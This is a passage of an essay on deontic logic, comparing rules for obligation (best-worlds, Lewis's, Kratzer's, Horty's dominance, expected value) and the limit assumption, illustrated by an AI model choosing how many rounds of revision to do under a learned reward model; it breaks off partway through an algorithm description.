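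In system E, one conflict of duties makes everything obligatory. Suppose B and not-B are both obligatory given A. Both would have to be true in every best possibility where A is true, so there are no such possibilities, and any third statement C is obligatory too. Parent and Benzmüller (2024), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, call this "deontic explosion" and confirm it with Isabelle/HOL, a program that constructs and checks proofs. They report that it has led most authors to assume that best possibilities exist, because D* then prevents the conflict.

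Adopting F restricts the logic to orderings that have best possibilities. The ordering in the revision example isn't one of them, so adopting F still doesn't give the assistant a best number of rounds. Whether logicians are justified in making that restriction is disputed.

### Lewis's rule

Lewis avoids the restriction by comparing possibilities directly. Under his rule, B is obligatory given A when some possibility with both A and B ranks above every possibility with A but without B. Logicians also call this the exists-forall rule, after the quantifiers "some" and "every". Parent lists Sven Danielsson and Bas van Fraassen as its co-inventors.

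*Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part I* (Goble, 2003) describes a rule on which B ought to hold if there is some possibility where B holds and B also holds in every possibility ranked at least as high. The ranking can continue upwards forever, since the rule never refers to its top.

If the ordering is complete and transitive and there are best possibilities, Lewis's rule gives the same duties as the best-worlds rule. If B holds in all the best possibilities, any of them can serve as the threshold, because every possibility at least as good as a best one is also best. Conversely, if B has a threshold, the best possibilities are at least as good as it, so B holds in all of them.

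Without a limit, Lewis's rule still distinguishes between duties. Under the unbounded scoring r(n) = n, three rounds rank above one and two, the only options with fewer than three, so the assistant ought to revise at least three times. Similarly, "at least k rounds" is obligatory for every k, because k rounds rank above every option with fewer.

No number of rounds satisfies all these duties, because stopping after n rounds violates the duty to do at least n + 1. Stopping after exactly seven rounds is also forbidden, because eight rounds are better, and the same is true of every other number. Yet the assistant ought to choose some number, because every option involves choosing one.

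More generally, something is obligatory here if it holds for every number of rounds from some point on, and permitted if it holds for infinitely many. The table compares the two rules, and its last two columns show "unconditional" duties.

| What the assistant does | Limit of five rounds, either rule | No limit, best-worlds rule | No limit, Lewis's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revises at least three times | obligatory | obligatory and forbidden | obligatory |
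| Revises exactly five times | obligatory | obligatory and forbidden | forbidden |
| Revises at most 1,000 times | obligatory | obligatory and forbidden | forbidden |
| Revises an even number of times | forbidden | obligatory and forbidden | permitted |

The last row implies, counterintuitively, that the assistant may revise an even number of times but may not revise twice, four times, six times or any other particular even number of times.

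The bounded scoring gives the same duties, because Lewis's rule uses only the ordering. The rule forbids stopping after a million rounds as strictly as stopping after one, even though stopping after a million gives up almost nothing.

### Duties that nobody can meet together

Lewis was aware of this consequence. His 1974 article describes an endless sequence of better and better worlds, with a statement for each position in the sequence. The first statement is true in every world except the first, the second in every world except the first two, and so on. Each statement ought to be true, but there is no world in which they are all true. Lewis concludes that "the full story of how things ought to be" is then not a possible story. The duties to revise at least two times, at least three times and so on have the same structure.

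The article also proves that the structure is general. Setting aside conditions under which nothing can be ranked, an ordering guarantees a possible full story if and only if it has no endless ascending sequences.

An assistant can still satisfy any finite collection of the duties. One that revises 50 times, for example, has done at least three rounds, at least ten and at least 50. If two duties have thresholds in a complete ordering, every option from the higher threshold upwards satisfies both, so the combined duty is also obligatory. The same reasoning works for any finite number of duties. But the threshold for "at least k rounds" is k, and there is no highest k, so the reasoning does not extend to all the duties together.

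An axiom like D* cannot exclude the problem under Lewis's rule, because a sentence can mention only finitely many duties. Lewis proves that any sentence that fails in some ordering also fails in one with finitely many worlds, at most 2^n if the sentence has n parts that are themselves sentences. Finite orderings have no endless sequences of better and better worlds, so ruling out such sequences would add no new theorems.

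Lewis's rule yields a usable answer once somebody sets a limit. Given that it does at most 50 rounds, the assistant ought to do 50. But the rule also forbids accepting the limit, since 51 rounds would be better than anything within it. As with the robbery, the limit ought not to be there, but given that it is, there is a best way to proceed.

The assistant can't decide by violating as few duties as possible, because every number of rounds violates infinitely many. Parent's *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics* instead counts one possibility as at least as good as another if it violates no duty that the other respects. Stopping after 100 rounds violates only duties that stopping after one round also violates, so it ranks higher. Applied to all the duties in the revision example, this method reproduces the original ordering, in which more rounds are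 better and no number is best. Parent applies it to finite sets of duties. A finite list would give the assistant a best option, but somebody would have to decide where to end it. If it ended at "at least 50 rounds", every option from 50 upwards would violate nothing and tie for best.

How serious this problem is depends on what "ought" is used for. Lewis says in *Reply to McMichael* (1978) that his subject is what ought to be, not what anyone in particular ought to do, though he expects parallel questions about personal duties. A description of how things ought to be can continue without end and still tell us which worlds are better. But an assistant has to stop revising at some point, and under the rule, wherever it could stop, it ought not to stop there. It is a further question whether this makes the assistant irrational or merely unlucky in its options.

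### Kratzer's version for incomplete orderings

In a complete ordering, a possibility ranks above every rival exactly when no rival is at least as good. When some possibilities are incomparable, a possibility can have no rival at least as good and still not rank above them all. Goble and Parent use the weaker condition to state Lewis's rule: B is obligatory if there is a possibility with B such that no possibility without B is at least as good.

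This produces a conflict when applied to the accurate report A and the clear report B. No other report is at least as good as A, so the assistant ought to hand over A. The same is true of B, so it ought to hand over B as well, but it can hand over only one of them.

Goble regards this as an advantage, because people do face conflicting duties. Sen's Ashraf, who can save either the ancient city of Nineveh or a thousand people, faces such a conflict if neither rescue is at least as good as the other. Under Lewis's rule, he ought to save the city and he ought to save the people, but it does not follow that he ought to do both, which is impossible, or that everything is obligatory. The thresholds for the two duties are incomparable, so neither is the higher one from which both duties hold. Parent and Benzmüller used a program that searches for counterexamples to confirm that a conflict under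 Lewis's rule need not make everything obligatory, and the counterexample needed only two possibilities.

In Goble's logic for such cases, called P, every logical truth is obligatory and no contradiction is. P retains the principle that whatever follows logically from something obligatory is also obligatory, but not the principle that two obligations always combine into one. If they did, Ashraf's conflict would make a contradiction obligatory, and because everything follows from a contradiction, everything would be obligatory.

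Somebody who wants consistent duties from an incomplete ordering can add another quantifier. Under the resulting rule, B is obligatory given A when the following holds for every possibility b with A:

- some possibility c with A is at least as good as b, and
- every possibility with A that is at least as good as c also has B.

Parent finds this pattern in work by the logicians John Burgess and Craig Boutilier, and a similar one in the linguist Angelika Kratzer's account of conditionals. Lewis's rule requires one threshold somewhere in the ordering, whereas Kratzer's version requires, for every starting point b, a threshold at least as good as b, so a duty must hold on every route up the ordering.

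For reports A and B, the conflict disappears. The only report at least as good as B is B itself, so the assistant is not obliged to hand over A. By the same reasoning, it is not obliged to hand over B. It ought to hand over one of them and may choose which.

In a complete and transitive ordering, the extra quantifier makes no difference. Suppose v is a threshold for some duty. Any starting point is either no better than v, in which case v is high enough, or at least as good as v, in which case the duty holds from the starting point upwards. Kratzer's version therefore gives the assistant the same unsatisfiable duties as Lewis's rule in the plain revision example.

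It does make a difference if the assistant can also pass the draft to the human editor, the only maximal option in that example. Under Lewis's rule, the assistant ought to use the editor, ought not to use the editor, and ought to revise at least k times for every k. Under Kratzer's version, for every k, it ought to either use the editor or revise at least k times. Using the editor satisfies all these duties and is permitted, while each particular number of rounds is forbidden. Yet using the editor is not obligatory, because moving to better options by revising more never leads to the editor.

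Parent shows that Kratzer's version violates rational monotony, the principle that doing something permitted leaves one's other duties in place. Suppose the assistant can revise once, revise twice, or use the editor. Revising twice is better than revising once, and using the editor is incomparable with both. The assistant ought not to stop after one round, because two rounds are better. It is also permitted not to revise twice, because it may use the editor. But given that it will not revise twice, no remaining option is better than one round, so the duty not to stop there lapses. This seems a minor drawback, since the duty existed only because the second round was available.

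Parent reports that, on incomplete orderings, Lewis's rule keeps a principle equivalent to rational monotony but loses D*, the axiom against conflicting duties. Kratzer's version keeps D* but loses the other principle. It seems more useful for an assistant that must choose between two reports, because it never makes incompatible choices obligatory, but it doesn't show that choosing either report sacrifices something. A developer who wants the assistant to flag such cases to a person would have a reason to prefer Lewis's rule.

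### McMichael's objection and Lewis's reply

In 1978 the philosopher Alan McMichael objected that Lewis's rule has unacceptable consequences when some good can exist in any amount. If worlds rank by their total good minus their total evil, then however bad an action is, some possible world contains both the action and enough additional good to outweigh it. Lewis's rule then permits almost any action and makes almost none obligatory.

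A variant of the revision example shows how this works. Suppose each round of revision adds one point to a report's score and a fabricated quotation subtracts 100. An honest report with one round scores 1, but a report with a fabricated quotation and 102 rounds scores 2. For any honest report, a fabricated one with 101 more rounds scores one point higher. No honest option ranks above all the fabricated ones, so the assistant has no duty to avoid fabrication.

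With a limit of 50 rounds, the best option is an honest report with 50 rounds, and honesty is obligatory. The same is true for every other limit, however high. Fabrication becomes permitted only when there is no limit.

The bounded scoring does not have this problem. Suppose a fabricated quotation lowers a report's score by only 0.01 points. Fabricated reports then always score below 0.99, and an honest report with 100 rounds scores exactly 0.99, so honesty is obligatory. Any penalty above zero has the same effect, even though there is still no best option. McMichael's objection therefore depends on goods without an upper limit, not merely on the absence of a best option.

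Lewis accepts the consequences and attributes them to the ordering. If only the total of good and evil matters, a kindness between two Martians can cancel out a harm to you, and anyone who holds this view should also believe that little is obligatory. The rule for "ought" only determines what follows from a given ordering, and choosing the right one, he writes, "is work for a moralist, not a semanticist".

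He supports this with a different ordering, in which the world with fewer sins is always better. Suppose Jesse robs a bank, and every world where he does contains at least sixteen sins. Given the robbery, there ought not to be a seventeenth, no matter how much good came with it. The result is the same if worlds with equally many sins are then ranked by their total good, which has no upper limit, because no amount of good can outweigh an extra sin.

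Lewis's reply defends the rule convincingly. The rule permits fabrication because of the assumption that revision can compensate for it without limit, and a rule that hid this would misrepresent the ordering. If every honest report instead ranked above every fabricated one, the same rule would make honesty obligatory.

### When the ordering was learned

The reply assumes we can ask someone to defend the ordering or choose a better one. But nobody directly chose a reward model's ordering. Developers chose the data and training method, judges compared particular responses, and training extended those judgements to responses no judge had seen.

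This extension can determine whether honesty is obligatory. Suppose judges compare reports with at most 100 rounds and always prefer an honest report to a fabricated one. A model that gives one point per round and subtracts 100 for fabrication fits all of these judgements, since the lowest honest score is 1 and the highest fabricated score is 0. So does a model that ranks every honest report above every fabricated one. The models first differ when a fabricated report has 101 rounds, which the first model ties with an honest report that has one. In a choice between those two reports, honesty is optional under the first model and obligatory under the second, and the judges' comparisons fit both models equally well.

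Lewis's moralist would settle this by deciding whether any amount of polish could make up for a fabricated quotation. A developer can ask the same question and choose a model whose ordering fits the answer, for example by putting a ceiling on the score for revision. The developer can then use Lewis's rule to test whether the learned ordering ranks some honest report above every fabricated one. Because this test covers all reports, scoring a sample is not enough. The developer would also need to know how the scores behave beyond the sample, and in particular whether they have a ceiling.

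There may also be no definite body of moral opinion for the ordering to agree with. Lewis doubts that one exists: "We disagree, we waver, we are confused." A reward model trained on such opinions still gives every response a single score, so it can imply a definite duty or permission on a matter that the judges had not settled among themselves. Calling that duty a consequence of their values would be misleading, even if it was correctly derived from the scores.

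Blaming the ordering is thus reasonable when the duties it implies are wrong, but less helpful when they are impossible to fulfil together. Suppose a developer corrects the model so that honesty always comes first and, among honest reports, more revision is always better. The assistant can fulfil its duty not to fabricate. But for every number k, it still has a duty to revise at least k times, and it can't fulfil all of these duties together. If the judges really think that each further round improves the report, the ordering contains no error for the developer to correct.

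## The dispute over the limit assumption

In the revision example, the best-worlds rule makes everything obligatory, and Lewis's rule creates duties that the assistant cannot fulfil together. Both problems would disappear if every situation had a best possibility, which is roughly what the limit assumption guarantees. *The Limit Assumption* (Kaufmann 2017) explains that linguists and philosophers want to use the assumption to simplify complicated rules, such as Kratzer's, which has layers of quantifiers. They would check only for truth in all the best possibilities, without changing which statements are true. Kratzer kept the complicated rule because she did not think we could assume that best possibilities always exist.

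### The line that might be longer

Much of the dispute concerns counterfactuals, which are statements about what would be true if something were different. Under the simple rule, "if A were true, B would be true" holds when B is true in all the worlds where A is true that most resemble the actual world. This is the same as the rule for "ought", except that worlds are ranked by their resemblance to the actual world instead of by how good they are.

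Lewis's counterexample uses conditionals that begin "if the line were more than one inch long", said of a line exactly one inch long. A world where the line is 1.1 inches long resembles ours more than one where it is 1.2 inches long, a world where it is 1.01 inches long resembles ours more still, and so on. No length above one inch is the closest to one inch. The simple rule then makes every such conditional true, including "if the line were more than one inch long, it would be a mile long".

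Blake Barley described a similar case for "ought" in an unpublished paper of the early 1980s. A person can turn a dial to any number from 0 to 1. Both 0 and 1 bring disaster, and in between, higher settings are better. She clearly ought not to turn the dial to 1, but the best-worlds rule makes that both obligatory and forbidden. Lewis's rule correctly forbids it. But for each setting below 1, his rule also requires her to turn the dial past that setting, and only 1 is past them all. Lewis thought a theory of "ought" had to allow for endless series of better and better worlds, which he called "a serious possibility".

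Defenders of the assumption reply that Lewis's own rule has strange results. Under that rule, if the line were more than one inch long, it would be shorter than 1.1 inches. It would also be shorter than 1.01 inches, than 1.001 inches, and so on for every length above one inch. Together, these consequences imply that a line longer than one inch would not be longer than one inch. This conflicts with infinite agglomeration, the principle that if each of infinitely many things would be true given A, they would all be true together given A. John Pollock, Hans Herzberger and Robert Stalnaker all discussed the principle in the 1970s and 1980s. Kocurek, in *Is Stalnaker's Semantics Complete?*, finds it highly plausible and counts it among the main reasons given for the limit assumption.

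Infinite agglomeration is plausible, but it cannot help the assistant. If, for every k, the assistant ought to revise at least k times, the principle implies that it ought to meet all these requirements together, which is impossible. A defender of the principle therefore has to deny that an ordering with no best option can arise, which is difficult because "more rounds are better" is enough to specify one.

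Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane consider the limit assumption safe for moral duties if there are finitely many agents, each agent has finitely many choices, and worlds in which everyone chooses the same way are equally good. Swanson, in *On the Treatment of Incomparability in Ordering Semantics and Premise Semantics*, replies that this argument concerns only the actual moral ordering. Someone who does not know whether the number of agents is finite can still say "for all I know, I must keep my promise", and a theory of "must" has to explain what that means. The reply is strong as a point about meaning, but a developer is concerned with only one system, and capping the number of rounds ensures that this system has finitely many choices.

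Lewis left it to moralists to deal with McMichael's objection, which Paul McNamara later named the confinement problem. The philosopher Christoph Fehige disagreed in a 1994 article on the limit assumption in deontic logic. He argued that logicians still have choices to make, and that no account of situations without a best option is free of flaws.

### Ignoring small differences

Stalnaker replies to Lewis that the purpose of a conversation determines which differences matter. If people are measuring to the nearest tenth of an inch, 1.1 inches is the closest length above one inch. A computer's limited precision has a similar effect in the revision example. Under the bounded scoring, rounding to two decimal places makes every number of rounds from 200 upwards tie for best, so the assistant ought to revise at least 200 times and may stop at any point from then on.

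Rounding has odd effects lower down the scale. Every number of rounds from 67 to 199 gets a rounded score of 0.99, although the true scores for 67 and 199 differ by almost 0.01. Yet 200 rounds rank above 199, even though the true score is only 0.000025 higher.

A developer could instead compare options in pairs and ignore any gap smaller than 0.01. Every number of rounds from 100 upwards is then best. But "equally good" is no longer transitive. 50 rounds tie with 60 and 60 tie with 100, but 100 rounds beat 50.

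| Differences to ignore | Best options, r(n) = 1 − 1/n | Best options, r(n) = n |
|---|---|---|
| Round to one decimal place | 20 rounds or more | none |
| Round to two decimal places | 200 rounds or more | none |
| Gaps smaller than 0.1 | 10 rounds or more | none |
| Gaps smaller than 0.01 | 100 rounds or more | none |

The remedy fails under the unbounded scoring because even rounding to the nearest million sorts the options into very large groups with no highest group. Both scorings produce the same ordering, so the ordering alone is not enough to tell whether the remedy would work.

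Where it does work, somebody has to decide how small a gap is negligible. One way is to use the Bradley–Terry model, in which a gap of 0.01 means that a judge would choose the better report 50.25% of the time. A developer could reasonably ignore that. Under the unbounded scoring, a report with one extra round would win 73% of the time, which is much harder to call negligible.

Stalnaker has a different answer for conversations in which every difference matters. He says it is inappropriate in them to begin a sentence with "if the line were more than an inch long", just as it would be to talk about the shortest line longer than one inch. Kocurek objects that people in those conversations can naturally begin this way, for example to say that the line would then be too long for what they need. The objection also applies to duties, since even if every round matters, it makes sense to say that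 an assistant that revises at least ten times ought not to fabricate quotations. And even if a speaker withdraws the awkward phrase, the assistant still has to stop after some number of rounds.

### When one best option is not enough

So far the limit assumption has been the claim that a best possibility exists. Kaufmann lists thirteen formulations from the linguistics literature and finds that they disagree about which sets of worlds must contain a best one. Most of the clearly stated ones require only that there be a best world among all those under consideration. Kaufmann shows that this is too weak if some worlds are incomparable. ("Best" here means maximal.)

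In the counterexample, the worlds are the natural numbers, and a list of standards determines their ranking. One standard is being even. The others are being an odd number no smaller than 1, an odd number no smaller than 3, and so on. One world is at least as good as another if it meets every standard that the other meets.

- The number 1 meets one standard, 3 meets two and 5 meets three, so each odd number is better than all the smaller ones. The odd numbers form an ascending chain.
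- Every even number meets only the first standard. The even numbers therefore tie with each other and are incomparable with the odd numbers.

The maximal numbers are the even ones, so the best-worlds rule implies that the number ought to be even. Under Kratzer's version, a duty must hold on every route up the ordering, including the one that starts at 1. Every number at least as good as 1 is odd, so there is no duty for the number to be even. The two rules disagree even though there are infinitely many best worlds.

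The revision example with the human editor has the same structure, since nobody can rank the editor against any given number of rounds. The best-worlds rule makes using the editor obligatory, but Kratzer's version does not.

The two rules agree about every possible duty exactly when, for each world, there is a maximal world at least as good as it. To see why this is enough, suppose B holds in all the maximal worlds. Given any world, take a maximal world v at least as good as it. Any world at least as good as v is also maximal, so B holds there too, and Kratzer's version makes B obligatory.

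The condition is also necessary. Suppose no maximal world is at least as good as some world u, and let B be the statement "this world is not at least as good as u". B is true in every maximal world, so the best-worlds rule makes it obligatory. But B is false in u and in every world at least as good as u, so Kratzer's version does not make it obligatory. In the editor case, u can be the world where the assistant stops after one round, and B then amounts to "the assistant uses the editor".

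Some authors require every non-empty set of worlds to have a best world. This is sufficient for the two rules to agree, but stronger than necessary. Suppose every even number were better than every odd number. The odd numbers would still form an endless series with no best member, but the two rules would agree because an even number could be reached from each odd one. Likewise, if passing the draft to the editor were better than any amount of revision, the endless series of possible revisions would not make the rules disagree.

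It would do harm once the editor went on holiday, because only the endless series remains if the assistant cannot use the editor. A condition can therefore remove the worlds that made the assumption true. Kaufmann points out that if any set of worlds can serve as a condition, all versions of the assumption are equivalent to the strongest one, which requires every set to have a best world.

Kaufmann traces the popularity of the weak version to a mistake that Lewis made in 1981. Lewis claimed that having a best world for each condition was enough to reduce Kratzer's rule to the simple one, even in incomplete orderings. In his proof, he took the set of worlds at least as good as a given one and assumed that it had a best member, which the weak version does not guarantee. The mistake did not damage Lewis's own theory, because his orderings were complete. In a complete and transitive ordering,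 a best world is at least as good as every other, so every such set contains it.

### Parent's four versions

Parent reaches a similar distinction from the logic of obligation. An ordering is limited if every possible condition has at least one best case. It is smooth if every case of a condition is either best or worse than one that is best. Each property has one version for optimal options and another for maximal options, giving four limit assumptions. In a transitive ordering, smoothness for maximal options, applied to all the options at once, is the same as Kaufmann's condition.

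The table applies the four versions to examples from earlier sections, taking all the options in each case together.

| Options | Limited, maximal | Smooth, maximal | Limited, optimal | Smooth, optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to five rounds | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Incomparable reports A and B | yes | yes | no | no |
| Any number of rounds, or the editor | yes | no | no | no |
| Any number of rounds | no | no | no | no |

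Smoothness always implies limitedness, and the version of each condition for optimal options implies the version for maximal options. If the ordering is complete, "optimal" and "maximal" mean the same thing, so the four versions reduce to two. If it is also transitive, all four are equivalent. A developer with one reward model can therefore ignore these distinctions, but they matter to a developer who combines separate models for accuracy and clarity.

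None of the four versions of the assumption excludes all endless series of improvements and nothing else in every ordering, although this is often said to be the assumption's purpose. Limitedness for maximal options allows the endless series beside the editor. Both versions for optimal options reject reports A and B, which contain no series. If the ordering is not transitive, smoothness for maximal options can reject a set of three options where x is better than y, y is better than z, and x and z are incomparable. Only x is maximal, but z is worse only than y. Parent knows of no better formulation and accepts the imperfection. He also notes that Bengt Hansson seems to have aimed only to ensure that whatever is obligatory is also permitted, and limitedness is enough for that.

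The choice between limitedness and smoothness affects which inferences are valid. Under a principle called cautious monotony, if B and C are both obligatory given A, then C is still obligatory given A and B, so doing one of your duties does not cancel another. Parent proves that adding this principle to system F gives exactly the logic of smooth orderings, whether "best" means optimal or maximal.

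The editor case shows what can go wrong without smoothness. Under the best-worlds rule for maximal options, the assistant ought to use the editor, so it also ought to either use the editor or revise exactly once. But given that it will do one of the two, neither is better than the other, so it may revise once. The duty to use the editor no longer holds, because the assistant is going to fulfil a weaker duty that follows from it.

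### Endless improvement that bypasses the best options

Kaufmann's condition makes the best-worlds rule agree with Kratzer's version, but Swanson argues that Kratzer's version is wrong for some incomplete orderings. In his example, John and Karen think that adding a child to a family always makes it better. They also think that two families are incomparable if each has a child the other lacks, and that they must stop at some finite number of children. They will have only boys unless they have an operation, which would let them conceive one girl but no children after her.

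After any number of boys, John and Karen can improve their family by having another boy or by having a girl, who must be their last child. Every family with a girl is maximal because it cannot grow. No all-boy family is maximal, but each is one child away from a maximal family. Kaufmann's condition therefore holds, and both rules imply that the couple must have a girl. Swanson finds this very counterintuitive, since nothing in their values favours girls and they could keep improving the family by having boys. The duty to have a girl would disappear if they could have at most n children, for any n, because a family of n boys would then be maximal too.

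Swanson's remedy is to consider every path up the ordering, including the endless path of all-boy families. A duty must hold from some point onwards on each path. Having a girl fails this test, because the all-boy path never includes one. Kaufmann shows that the best-worlds rule agrees with Swanson's rule only under a stronger limit assumption, which requires a best option on every path that cannot be extended.

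An assistant could face a choice with the same structure. Suppose that after any round of revision it can lock the report, which improves the formatting but prevents further revision, and that nobody has compared locked reports with different numbers of rounds. Every locked report is then maximal, and no unlocked one is. Both the best-worlds rule and Kratzer's version require the assistant to lock the report and allow it to do so after one round. The assistant now has a permissible option, but only because people have not made the comparisons that would probably favour a report with more revision. Swanson's rule does not require locking, which seems right, because the assistant could always improve the report by revising it again instead.

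### What the assumption does to proofs

Lewis showed that excluding endless series adds no new theorems, and concluded that the limit assumption makes no difference to the logic of counterfactuals. Kocurek shows that the assumption can make a large difference when an argument has infinitely many premises.

The result depends on whether the assumption applies to propositions or to sentences. In this theory, a proposition is any set of possible worlds. The propositional version requires a closest world in every non-empty set, while the sentential version requires one only in those that a sentence of the formal language describes. If there are infinitely many worlds, there are more sets than sentences, so the sentential version is weaker.

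Kocurek's proof uses an infinite list of premises, which can be translated into duties about revision. For every number i, the list contains two statements:

- It is possible for the assistant to revise exactly i times.
- Given that it revises exactly i or i + 1 times, it ought not to revise exactly i times.

Any finite selection from this list could be true in an ordering with a best option, because the selection has a highest number, and a limit just above it would make every selected statement true. But the whole list contradicts the propositional version. Suppose every set of possibilities has a best member. Then there is a best possibility among those in which the assistant revises a finite number of times, and in it the assistant revises n times for some n. That possibility is also best among those with n or n + 1 rounds, so it is permissible to revise n times, which the list forbids.

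A proof can use only finitely many premises. Since any finite selection is consistent, no correct proof can derive a contradiction from the list, even though the propositional version implies that the premises cannot all be true. Stalnaker's semantics for counterfactuals is therefore incomplete if it uses the propositional version, because some things that follow from a set of premises have no proof. Stalnaker and Richmond Thomason constructed a complete proof system for the semantics with the sentential version. The infinite list is consistent on that version, because no finite sentence in the formal language need describe the whole endless series. Stalnaker used both versions at different times. Pollock and Herzberger used the sentential one, as did Ken Warmbrōd, who published a defence of the assumption in 1982.

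Defenders of the assumption therefore have to choose between its two versions. Only the propositional version guarantees infinite agglomeration, which was one of the main reasons for accepting the assumption, and only the sentential version allows a complete proof system. Kocurek thinks incompleteness might be worth accepting, especially since some system still proves every individual sentence that is always true. He finds the sentential version hard to defend by itself, because it is unclear why endless series should occur only where our language cannot describe them. In the revision example, the English sentence "the assistant hands over a report after some finite number of rounds" describes the whole series, so an English version of the sentential assumption fails too.

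The missing proofs would matter little to a developer who gives an assistant a short list of instructions. They would matter more if a program kept generating new duties and a theorem prover checked them in batches, because every finite batch could pass even if the complete list left the assistant with no best option.

### What a designer has to assume

A developer who programs an assistant to do whatever all its best options have in common needs a best option in every situation where the assistant will use the rule. Checking the full set of options once is not enough, because a request can exclude the best one. Suppose a human expert's report scores 1 and the assistant's own reports score 1 − 1/n for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The rule works because the expert's report is best. But if a user asks for a report the assistant has written itself, no best option remains, since each report scores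 lower than the next. If the ordering is also incomplete, the developer needs a best option that is at least as good as every other option. Otherwise, the developer could find an option that nothing beats and miss an endless series of better and better options that can't be compared with it.

A program might give no warning when the assumption fails. Python's standard function for checking whether every item on a list passes a test, for example, returns "true" if the list is empty. If an assistant with no best options used it to check whether an action belonged to all of them, every action would pass. The developer should therefore first check that the list isn't empty.

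A developer, unlike a philosopher analysing the word "ought", can make the limit assumption true by capping the number of rounds or rounding the scores. The developer then needs a separate reason for choosing that cap or degree of rounding, because the judges whose preferences produced the ordering never said how precise the scores should be.

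## Computing an agent's obligations from its reward function

The rules so far concern what ought to be the case, but a developer needs to know what the assistant ought to do. The two can differ when the assistant doesn't fully control the outcome. Suppose it can hand over a report that scores 5, or first run an unreliable formatting tool that will either raise the score to 10 or cut it to 0. The best outcome is the one where the assistant runs the tool and it works, so the best-worlds rule implies that the assistant ought to run it. But the assistant can't choose whether the tool works, and it is odd to say it has a duty to take that risk.

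In *Agency and deontic logic*, Horty (2001) rejects the common assumption that an agent ought to do something exactly when it ought to be the case that the agent does it. He instead treats action as a choice under uncertainty.

### Dominance between actions

Horty starts with a tree of moments that branches towards the future. Each complete path through the tree is a history, and each history has a value. An action is the set of histories that are still possible after the agent acts. Running the tool contains two histories, with values 10 and 0, while handing over the report at once contains one, with value 5. An agent "sees to it" that A if A is true in every history its action leaves open. An agent that runs the tool therefore doesn't see to it that the report scores 10, because the report scores 0 in one of the two histories.

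Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, set out how Horty compares actions. One set of histories is at least as good as another if every history in the first is worth at least as much as every history in the second. For each combination of choices the other agents could make, each action leaves a set of possible histories. One action is at least as good as another if its set is at least as good as the other's for every such combination. It dominates the other if it is at least as good as the other, but the other is not at least as good as it.

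For example, suppose a reviewer will read the report either quickly or carefully.

| Assistant's action | Quick reading | Careful reading |
|---|---|---|
| One round of revision | 3 | 6 |
| Two rounds of revision | 4 | 8 |

Two rounds dominate one because they score higher whether the reviewer reads quickly or carefully. This result depends on holding the reviewer's choice fixed. If we compared all the histories at once, neither action would dominate, because two rounds with a quick reading score less than one round with a careful reading.

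Under Horty's rule, an agent ought to see to it that A when, for every action K that does not guarantee A, there is an action K′ such that:

- K′ dominates K,
- K′ guarantees A, and
- every action at least as good as K′ also guarantees A.

If the agent has finitely many actions, at least one is maximal, meaning no other action dominates it. (Parent points out that Horty calls such actions "optimal".) Every non-maximal action is then dominated by a maximal one, so the rule simplifies to requiring that the agent see to it that A when all its maximal actions guarantee A. In the formatting example, neither action dominates the other, so the assistant has no duty to run the tool or to avoid it.

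Shea-Blymyer and Abbas used the simpler form to examine Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules for autonomous cars from Intel's Mobileye division. Under one rule, a car must wait for others to give it the right of way rather than take it. A natural formalisation is that each car ought to see to it that it either stays out of the junction or has permission from every other car. But if a car skids on a wet road and can't stay out, this formula implies that it ought to see to it that every other car gives way, which is unreasonable because it doesn't control them. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas replaced the formula with one that requires a car to stay out only if it has not been granted the right of way.

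### The revision example without a best action

The full rule compares actions with each other and doesn't require a best one, so it applies to unlimited revision. Let each action be a number of rounds of revision, with a single certain outcome. For any k, k rounds dominate every smaller number of rounds, and every action at least as good as k rounds also involves at least k. So for every k, the assistant ought to revise at least k times, as under Lewis's rule, and it still can't fulfil all these duties together.

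When every action's outcome is certain, Horty's rule gives the same duties as Kratzer's version, which matches Lewis's rule when the ordering is complete.

When outcomes are uncertain, an endless series of improving options can include some that no other option dominates. Suppose that luck can move the bounded score 1 − 1/n up or down by as much as 0.1. Four rounds then score between 0.65 and 0.85, and 20 rounds score between 0.85 and 1.05, so 20 rounds dominate four. But five rounds can score as much as 0.9, and the lowest possible score is below 0.9 for any number of rounds, so nothing dominates five rounds or more. The assistant therefore ought to revise at least five times, and it may stop at any point after the fifth round.

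The amount of luck determines the threshold. If luck moved the score by at most 0.01, the assistant would have to revise at least 50 times. Unlike a cap or a rounding rule, this threshold can be a fact about the situation. But it does not help with the unbounded scoring, where enough extra rounds outweigh any fixed amount of luck. It also permits a poor choice, since a report with five rounds scores almost 0.2 less on average than one with a million. Dominance still allows five rounds because a lucky report with five can outscore an unlucky one with a million.

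### Expected value instead of dominance

Logicians who want stronger duties under uncertainty weigh outcomes by their probability. In the Miners' Puzzle, a standard test, ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, each equally likely, and a flood is coming. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one saves nobody, and blocking neither saves nine. No action dominates another, so Horty's rule doesn't require leaving both shafts open. Weighing outcomes by probability favors leaving them open, because blocking one saves only five miners on average.

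Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, applies a new logic to this puzzle. In this logic, an action is obligatory when it maximises expected deontic value, which combines how desirable its outcomes are with how likely they are. The logic covers several agents with incomplete information, and Cignarale gives a complete proof system for it.

When duties are computed from expected value, they depend on whose probabilities are used. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021) use the agent's own beliefs in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*. In their example, an anaesthetist reads on a chart that a patient has an empty stomach and gives an anaesthetic. The chart is wrong, and the patient dies. She ought to have given the anaesthetic according to her justified beliefs, but not according to the facts. The logic includes both duties, which helps to separate causing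 a death from being to blame for it. An assistant that relies on a mistaken reward model could be in a similar position.

### Checking obligations by machine

*Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2022) uses expected value to derive the obligations of reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The method starts from a Markov decision process, which models the agent's states, actions and rewards. Each possible run of the process is treated as a history, whose value is its discounted sum of rewards. An action is then optimal in the logic exactly when an optimal policy could begin with it.

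One of their examples shows how this differs from dominance. The first action gives an equal chance of 10 or 5, for an expected value of 7.5. The second leads to a choice between a certain 7 and a gamble with a 70% chance of 8 and a 30% chance of 4. The gamble's expected value is 6.8, so an agent that chooses well later can expect 7. The first action is therefore optimal, and the agent ought to see to whatever is true in both of that action's outcomes. Neither action dominates the other, because the first can yield 5 when the second could yield 7, and the second can yield 4, which is worse than either outcome of the first. Horty's rule would therefore not require the first action.

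To test whether an agent ought to see to it that A, their algorithm does the following:

1. Set the answer to "true".
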